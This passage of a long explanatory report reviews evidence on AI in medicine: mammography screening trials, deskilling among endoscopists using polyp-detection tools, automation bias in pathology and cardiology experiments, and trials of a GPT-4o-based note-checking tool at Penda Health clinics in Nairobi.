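The concern is greatest for *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. First-generation software was associated with more DCIS (1.2 versus 0.9 cases per 1,000 in the digital study) but not with more invasive cancer. In PRAIM, detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000, including about 0.6 cases of DCIS. Detection of DCIS rose by 68% (30% to 117%), while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, though that increase is uncertain (−4% to +21%).

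MASAI's results are more encouraging. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and detections of the lowest grade of DCIS did not increase. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100, and these cancers tend to grow slowly.

Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, MASAI's AI group had about 420 cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have made the totals roughly equal, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. The AI procedure presumably found some of the extra cancers early, before they would have turned up at the next screening. Others may never have caused trouble. We can't tell from the totals how many were of each kind, but a drop in cancers at the next screening round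 would suggest early detection.

The extra cancers also raise the AI group's sensitivity, because each one counts as a cancer found. With 355 cancers in total and the same 82 interval cancers, the group's sensitivity would have been about 77% instead of 80.5%. That is still higher than with double reading, but by about half as much.

### Countries with one reader, and newer trials

American clinics can't assume they would get MASAI's result. Most of its reduction in reading workload came from dropping second readings, which American clinics don't do. Their radiologists also recall far more women, so an AI that adds a few recalls in Sweden might add many more in the United States, or might reduce them by reassuring radiologists about low-risk women. Finding out would take a trial that compares one radiologist using AI with one radiologist alone. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested how well radiologists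 read when the AI is unavailable after years of using it.

Results vary with the software and how clinics use it, even among European programmes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Swedish study in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut recalls by 20.5%. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found no overall difference from double reading in cancers detected (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96–1.07) or recalls (1.00, 0.88–1.15). Some of those studies may understate the benefit because they used old mammograms. If only the AI flags an old image, nobody recalled the woman at the time, so the records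 may not include a cancer that the AI spotted.

The British study of Google's AI system, which supplied the 43.7% figure, also ran the software at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Data from these sites differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold at which the AI flags an examination. A clinic that skipped this step could get many more false alarms or missed cancers than it expected from a trial.

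A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It should show whether MASAI's benefits hold in a second country, but England also uses two readers, so the trial may provide little evidence about single reading.

Another trial used AI to add an examination instead of removing a reader. In ScreenTrustMRI, the AI picked out women at high risk of breast cancer whose mammograms radiologists had judged clear. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. Used this way, the AI can cause a missed cancer only if radiologists become less careful because they know it will check after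 them. The more likely harms are needless scans and more overdiagnosis.

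## Polyp detection in colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

The large mammography studies did not establish how well radiologists read without AI once they are used to having it. Researchers have begun to test this in colonoscopy, where the same doctors often work with a detection tool on some days and without it on others. *Deskilling* is the loss of unaided ability through regular use of a tool. It can harm patients and distort the trials that measure a tool's benefit.

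In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. She looks mainly for *adenomas*, growths that sometimes turn into cancer, and usually removes any she finds. The AI tool analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining). The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains something worth removing. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026) reports that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice.

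Nobody knows during a colonoscopy which adenomas the doctor has missed, so hospitals track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But older people and men have more adenomas, so a doctor's rate can change with her mix of patients even if her skill stays the same.

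### Whether the extra polyps matter

The tool raises detection in most randomised trials. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (2025) relied on a review of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. The average detection rate was 44.7% with the tool and 36.7% without it. For advanced growths, which are more likely to become cancer, the figures were 12.7% and 11.5%. Doctors using the tool also found more polyps that were not precancerous.

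Some trials found little or no gain from AI, especially among doctors who were already good. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) reports no benefit among highly experienced German endoscopists. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, reports that most of the additional adenomas found with AI were tiny, and that doctors found about as many advanced ones without it.

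Removing a tiny adenoma may prevent a cancer, or the adenoma may have been overdiagnosed, like some of the breast cancers that AI helped radiologists find. Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) point out in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* that no randomised trial has yet shown that the tool reduces cancers or deaths. The European society instead used a simulation, which predicted 71 bowel cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years with the tool and 82 without it, and 13 deaths instead of 15. It also predicted that 635 more patients would need repeat colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

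In the simulation, a higher detection rate protects patients equally whether it comes from the tool or from a better doctor. This assumption is doubtful because a doctor with a high rate probably inspects the whole bowel more carefully and finds more lesions of every kind, while the tool's extra detections may be mostly small adenomas.

The society's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation to use the tool. Another international panel considered the same evidence and weakly recommended against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation either way in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*.

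An American analysis of health records looks more favourable. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports that AI-assisted colonoscopy was associated with nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancers. But the researchers compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025 (HMP Global Learning Network, *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*), so any other improvement in colonoscopy between those periods would count as a benefit of AI.

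### Four Polish centres before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced a detection tool in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

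The researchers compared roughly three months before the tool arrived with three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

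The doctors' detection rate without the tool fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), but the data are too sparse to rule out a considerable fall.

Budzyń and his co-authors think that doctors who get used to the tool's prompts become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without them. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when a detection tool was running. That fits their explanation, but the experiment shows how doctors search with the tool on, while the Polish result concerns colonoscopies done without it.

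### Other explanations for the fall

The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list for diagnostic examinations. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the records lack a reason for referral in 37% of cases. The doctors may also have been in more of a hurry, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took.

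The last row of the table somewhat supports the idea that the patients or the working conditions changed. In the randomised trials pooled in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), the tool that the Polish centres used raised detection by about 26%. An increase of that size from 28.4% would give a rate of about 36%. The doctors' rate with the tool was 25.3%, lower than before they had it, though that difference could be chance. Deskilling could explain this only if the doctors' own searching had worsened by more than the tool could make up for. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower both of the later rates.

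The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

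They argue that a change in skill over time is an unlikely explanation, because such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. But this also makes it harder to believe that part-time use of a tool cut the doctors' detection rate by a fifth in that time. A lapse in attention is more plausible than a loss of skill, and attention might recover quickly.

In the *Nature* news article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) says of such findings that "early results are in" and "they're not good". Budzyń and two co-authors were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, calling it "hypothesis-generating" and asking for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

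### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of unaided skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection tool, while they used it and after the researchers withdrew it. The trial measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

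| | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after removal than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7% (95% interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise), compared with a 31% fall in Poland.

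Both results may still be right. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which could account for much of the fall in detection in Poland. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it. If they were largely ignoring it, they had little chance to come to depend on it.

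A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison, because its doctors went on using the tool. The hospital installed the tool in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). In 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, detection without the tool did not decline. But the doctors may have improved with practice, which could hide some deskilling. The research team also included developers of the tool. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), contrasts it with a fall in detection in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but the Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists.

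The evidence that these tools cause deskilling is weak, and the evidence that any loss of skill lasts is weaker. Doctors who switch between working with and without them may still become modestly less attentive.

### How deskilling can inflate a tool's benefit

Even a temporary drop in unaided skill would make trials overstate a tool's benefit. Suppose the doctors at a hospital find adenomas in 300 of every 1,000 patients before the hospital buys a detection tool. A year later, the same doctors find them in 320 patients per 1,000 with the tool and 270 without it. A trial that started then would show a gain of 50 patients per 1,000, but the gain over the rate before the purchase is only 20.

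Write u₀ for the unaided rate before adoption, u₁ for the unaided rate afterwards and a for the aided rate. Then

a − u₁ = (a − u₀) + (u₀ − u₁).

The trial measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the net effect of adopting the tool, and the second is the skill doctors have lost, which the trial wrongly counts as part of the benefit. If the hospital uses the tool for only half its patients, doctors will find adenomas in an average of 295 per 1,000 patients, fewer than before the hospital bought the tool. The hospital has to use the tool for at least 60% of patients to match its earlier detection rate.

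In the Polish data, the detection rate with the tool was 25.3%, which is 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months (22.4%) but 3.1 points lower than in colonoscopies before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in unaided detection in control groups explains part of the benefit in the randomised trials. Other changes between the two Polish periods could have produced the same pattern, so these figures can't show how much of that benefit is real.

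In both cases, the people in the comparison group had already used the tool. If judges in Dane County learned from the scores, this biased the bail trial in the opposite direction.

### Trials with a fair baseline

One solution is to compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who have never had it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) did this with more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received a tool, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without one. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points. Deskilling can't have inflated it, because the doctors in the comparison group had no tool to depend on.

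This is good evidence that the tool increases detection. The increase is smaller than the 8-point average in the 44 trials, but deskilling need not be the reason, because the veterans' hospitals started with higher detection rates and their doctors did not always use the tool. The researchers could not measure deskilling because they didn't know which colonoscopies at the equipped facilities had used the tool. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, they also did not find a clear increase in cancers or in serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancer.

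The veterans' health service then decided to buy the tool for all its facilities. A large purchaser can keep a comparison group for longer by introducing a tool to its hospitals in stages, in random order. Each month, researchers can then compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting for it, so a change like the suspension of Polish screening would affect both groups.

To measure deskilling as well, the equipped hospitals could switch the tool off on randomly chosen days. The waiting hospitals would supply u₀, and the equipped hospitals would supply both u₁ (tool off) and a (tool on). The days without the tool would need to be part of ordinary work, because doctors who know they are being tested may try harder. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of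 performance with and without it.

Researchers can also look among trainees for people who have not yet used the tool. Syfrah lists a trial that randomly assigns trainees to learn colonoscopy with or without it. The researchers will measure how many adenomas each group misses at the end of the first year, and again after the groups swap.

### When lost skill harms patients

Deskilling does the most obvious harm when the tool is unavailable. In the invented hospital, if the tool were permanently withdrawn, doctors would find adenomas in 270 patients per 1,000 instead of the original 300, so 30 more would have undetected adenomas. A doctor who moved to a hospital without the tool would have the same problem. Brief outages have less effect on the total. If the tool is down for 5% of patients, doctors still find adenomas in about 318 per 1,000, though patients examined during an outage are worse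 off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. Bainbridge's warning about operators who must take over with too little practice applies here too.

Lost skill can also do harm while the tool is working, because the doctor still has to find what it misses. The software can't mark a polyp that a fold hides from the camera. Serrated lesions are another concern because they are often flat and pale, and an estimated 15% to 30% of bowel cancers develop through the serrated pathway. The Israeli gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the software's boxes instead of polyps and miss such lesions. The pooled trials suggest that some tools help doctors find serrated lesions, so this harm is possible but unproven.

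In other circumstances, deskilling may do no harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may practise spotting polyps less because they give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators. If the tool is nearly always available and doctors using it miss fewer dangerous growths than they did before they had it, patients benefit even if the doctors would do worse alone. To show this, researchers would have to compare aided doctors with the unaided doctors of the past, or with doctors who never had the tool.

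Trainees risk never acquiring the skill. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the veterans' study warned that the tool could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until it is taken away. The less experienced Norwegians did not get worse after losing the tool, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Some did very few afterwards, in one case only 14.

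## Diagnostic advice to doctors, right and wrong

A trial of a detection tool in a working hospital measures the combined effect of its good and bad advice, because nobody controls when the tool makes a mistake. Experimenters can separate these effects by giving doctors cases with known answers, and some choose in advance which advice will be wrong. Doctors in these experiments often follow bad advice. Yet a study of nearly 40,000 clinic visits in Nairobi found fewer errors when a language model checked clinicians' work. Both results could be true of the same doctors, mainly because real tools are wrong much less often than the tools in most experiments.

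### Pathologists who judged every image twice

Before testing a tumour's genes, a laboratory needs to know what share of the cells in the sample are cancer cells. If the share is too low, the test can miss a mutation and mislead the doctors choosing a treatment. Pathologists usually estimate the share by eye and often disagree. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate it in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI model whose mistakes arose naturally.

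With the AI, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share for one type of DNA test. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. The researchers divide the 38 by all 560 estimates made with the AI to get an "automation bias rate" of about 7%.

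This 7% is the rate of introduced errors per decision. To measure how often experts gave in to bad advice, we would have to divide the 38 by the number of cases in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, which the paper doesn't give. If there were 150 such cases, for example, the rate would be about 25%.

On this count the AI introduced more errors than it corrected, even though the average estimate improved. Suppose 27% of the cells in an image are cancerous. The expert first says 36%, the AI says 12%, and the expert then settles halfway between them at 24%. Her miss has shrunk from nine points to three, but she is now on the wrong side of 25%, and the laboratory may reject a usable sample. (The two counts leave out changes that went against the AI's advice, so they don't give the full net effect.)

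Settling about halfway was typical. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight is

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it. In earlier research, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. In a statistical model of the pathologists' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. They moved towards the AI even when it was inaccurate, though less far. More experienced experts relied on it less, and experts working against the countdown relied on it more. The countdown did not change the number of introduced errors, which was 19 both with and without it, but the average miss in those cases was 28 points instead of 19. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

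By matching each expert's two answers, the researchers could count introduced errors directly, which isn't possible in a trial with two separate groups. The two-week break probably made the experts less inclined to defend their first answers. But an expert who says 27% one day might say 24% two weeks later without any advice, and if the AI was on the wrong side too, the change would count as automation bias. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many of the 38 errors arose this way. The round with AI also came second every time, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

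### Advice that gets worse

A tool that has worked well for months can start to fail, for instance after a software update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told all 48 that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

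Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of them also answered before seeing each piece of advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to have caused the fall. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided, so the AI was already doing net harm when it was right 60% of the time.

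Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as good as before. They seem to have taken disagreements with the AI as evidence of their own mistakes.

Given what they had been told, that was a reasonable conclusion. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that it is the AI are

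(0.96 × 0.20) to (0.04 × 0.80), or 6 to 1.

Once the AI's real accuracy has fallen to 50%, the odds are 4 to 1 in the doctor's favour. But she will keep deferring to the AI as long as she believes the old figure, and participants seem to have received no feedback that would have corrected that belief.

Few real tools would be wrong every time, as the tool was in the last block. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. The second and third blocks are a better guide to what might happen in a hospital.

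Radiologists were just as easy to mislead in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

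| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, these figures only compare good suggestions with bad ones, so they don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been with no suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have been 60% accurate alone, bad suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and good ones raised it by about 20.

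*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, according to the summary, but this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

Similar errors affect real patients. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

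### Explanations, and deciding first

If a tool explains its advice, a doctor may spot a flaw in the reasoning. Language models seem well suited to this because they can explain a diagnosis in ordinary language, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out. But according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez suspects that the models' fluent, confident language makes this problem worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

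The AI in the pathology experiment also explained its answers by marking the cells it had detected and showing examples to illustrate its reasoning, so an expert could have seen where it had miscounted. The experts still made 38 errors by following its advice. They might have made more without the explanations, but the experiment did not include a version that gave only the number.

Another remedy is to make doctors give their own answer before they see the advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which aims to make people think about a case themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance on AI, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help doctors notice and overrule a failing tool.

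In the heart-sound trial, participants who decided before seeing the advice did no better overall than those who saw the advice first. In the last block they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%, where guessing would have given 50%. All the advice in that block was wrong, so it could not have corrected anyone, and many participants must have abandoned a correct answer they had just given. The difference between the groups is only modestly significant and may not recur. But deciding first can't solve the problem if the doctor trusts the AI more than herself, because it only makes her aware of each disagreement.

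Deciding first may still be worth the time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. It also leaves a record of the doctor's unaided decision, which a hospital could use to count errors the tool introduced. A sudden rise in disagreements between doctors and the tool would be an early sign that something was wrong with the tool.

Remedies that make doctors more sceptical could also lead them to reject good advice, which they already do often. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, so following it would have caught them all, yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its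 help. Most of their mistakes involved a type of severe narrowing that is harder to recognise, and they kept making these mistakes after the AI gave them the right answer.

### A language model that checks notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain, usually without a doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as she completes each part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then carry on as before.

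Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed the problem "on any other day" and the child would have gone home. She credits the AI tool for the difference.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested whether such corrections were common. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results are for visits from March onwards. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated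 from the reductions the paper reports.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. It had many errors to prevent, since the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits where it wasn't used.

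The tool had much less effect in February, its first month. Diagnostic errors were 6.4% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4.3% lower, and either difference could be due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits with the tool ended with a red alert unresolved. The share was about the same in the comparison group, where the software ran but nobody saw the alerts. Penda then encouraged clinicians to use the tool by appointing enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions", coaching clinicians individually and telling them how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

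Penda attributes much of the improvement to this campaign. But during the first month Penda had also revised the instructions to the model and fixed delays that made alerts arrive too late, so the campaign may explain only part of the improvement.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool, which would be the opposite of deskilling. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that triggered fewer alerts.

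The same doubt applies to the main results, because the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. If two clinicians gave a patient the same advice about follow-up but only one wrote it down, the other would appear to have made an error. The ratings were also somewhat subjective. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

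The Penda study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. How patients feel may also be a poor measure of good care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

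Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died. The one in the tool group was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen. The infant died in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

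The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If visits stayed that long, clinics would have to see fewer patients, hire more staff or make people wait. Comparing error rates per visit would not capture any harm this caused.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyze the results and write the paper. Nearly all the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how far their interests could have affected the results, but a test by other researchers was clearly desirable.

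### The randomised trial that followed

A second trial began at Penda's clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports it. Most of the authors are from research institutions in Kenya and Britain, though some work for Penda. PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Penda did not campaign for the tool's use this time.

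The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reverses the direction because clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and only 401 to the other. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted difference is statistically significant.

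Reviewers also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

Diagnoses and treatment plans improved a lot, but patients' outcomes did not. In the first study physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits, while in the second only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors that reviewers identify therefore seem to do no serious harm within two weeks, probably because most minor illnesses get better anyway. If treatment failures had fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would have dropped from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial was designed to detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%, so it gives good reason to doubt a large benefit to patients but can't confirm or rule out a modest one.

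The trial also came so soon after the first study that some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool recently. Anything they had learned from it would make the tool appear less useful. The same may have happened in Dane County if the judges learned from the scores.

The trial did not find the same increase in time, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Reviewers did not attribute any serious harm to the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

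The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 and mostly or definitely safe in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians seem to have ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

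### From vulnerability to harm

The experiments measure how vulnerable doctors are to wrong advice. The harm in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong, how often the doctor would have been wrong without it, and how often good advice corrects her. Write

- r for the share of cases in which the advice is wrong,
- e for the doctor's error rate without advice,
- v for the share of her right judgements that wrong advice overturns, and
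- c for the share of her wrong judgements that right advice corrects.

If the doctor's mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, the tool changes her error rate by

r(1 − e)v − (1 − r)ec.

The first term is introduced errors and the second is corrected errors. Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong in 20% of cases, wrong advice overturns 60% of her right judgements, and right advice corrects 40% of her wrong ones. She is then more likely to adopt the tool's mistakes than its corrections. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

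| Share of advice that is wrong | Introduced errors | Corrected errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 144 | 56 | 88 more errors |
| 10% | 48 | 72 | 24 fewer errors |
| 5% | 24 | 76 | 52 fewer errors |

The doctor is equally vulnerable to wrong advice in every row. In the first row, where the advice is wrong as often as in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, the tool does considerable harm. It does more good than harm when the advice is wrong in fewer than about 14% of cases.

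A tool must be more accurate to help a better doctor. If a second doctor is wrong in only 5% of cases when working alone, and responds to advice in the same way as the first, the tool helps her only if it is wrong in fewer than about 3.4% of cases. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would therefore help the first doctor and harm the second. So specialists might not benefit from AI Consult as much as Penda's clinical officers, who had more errors to correct.

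Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) provide real figures for a similar calculation in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's clinicians were using an earlier version of the tool that gave advice only when they clicked a button. Reviewers compared the notes from before the advice with the final version.

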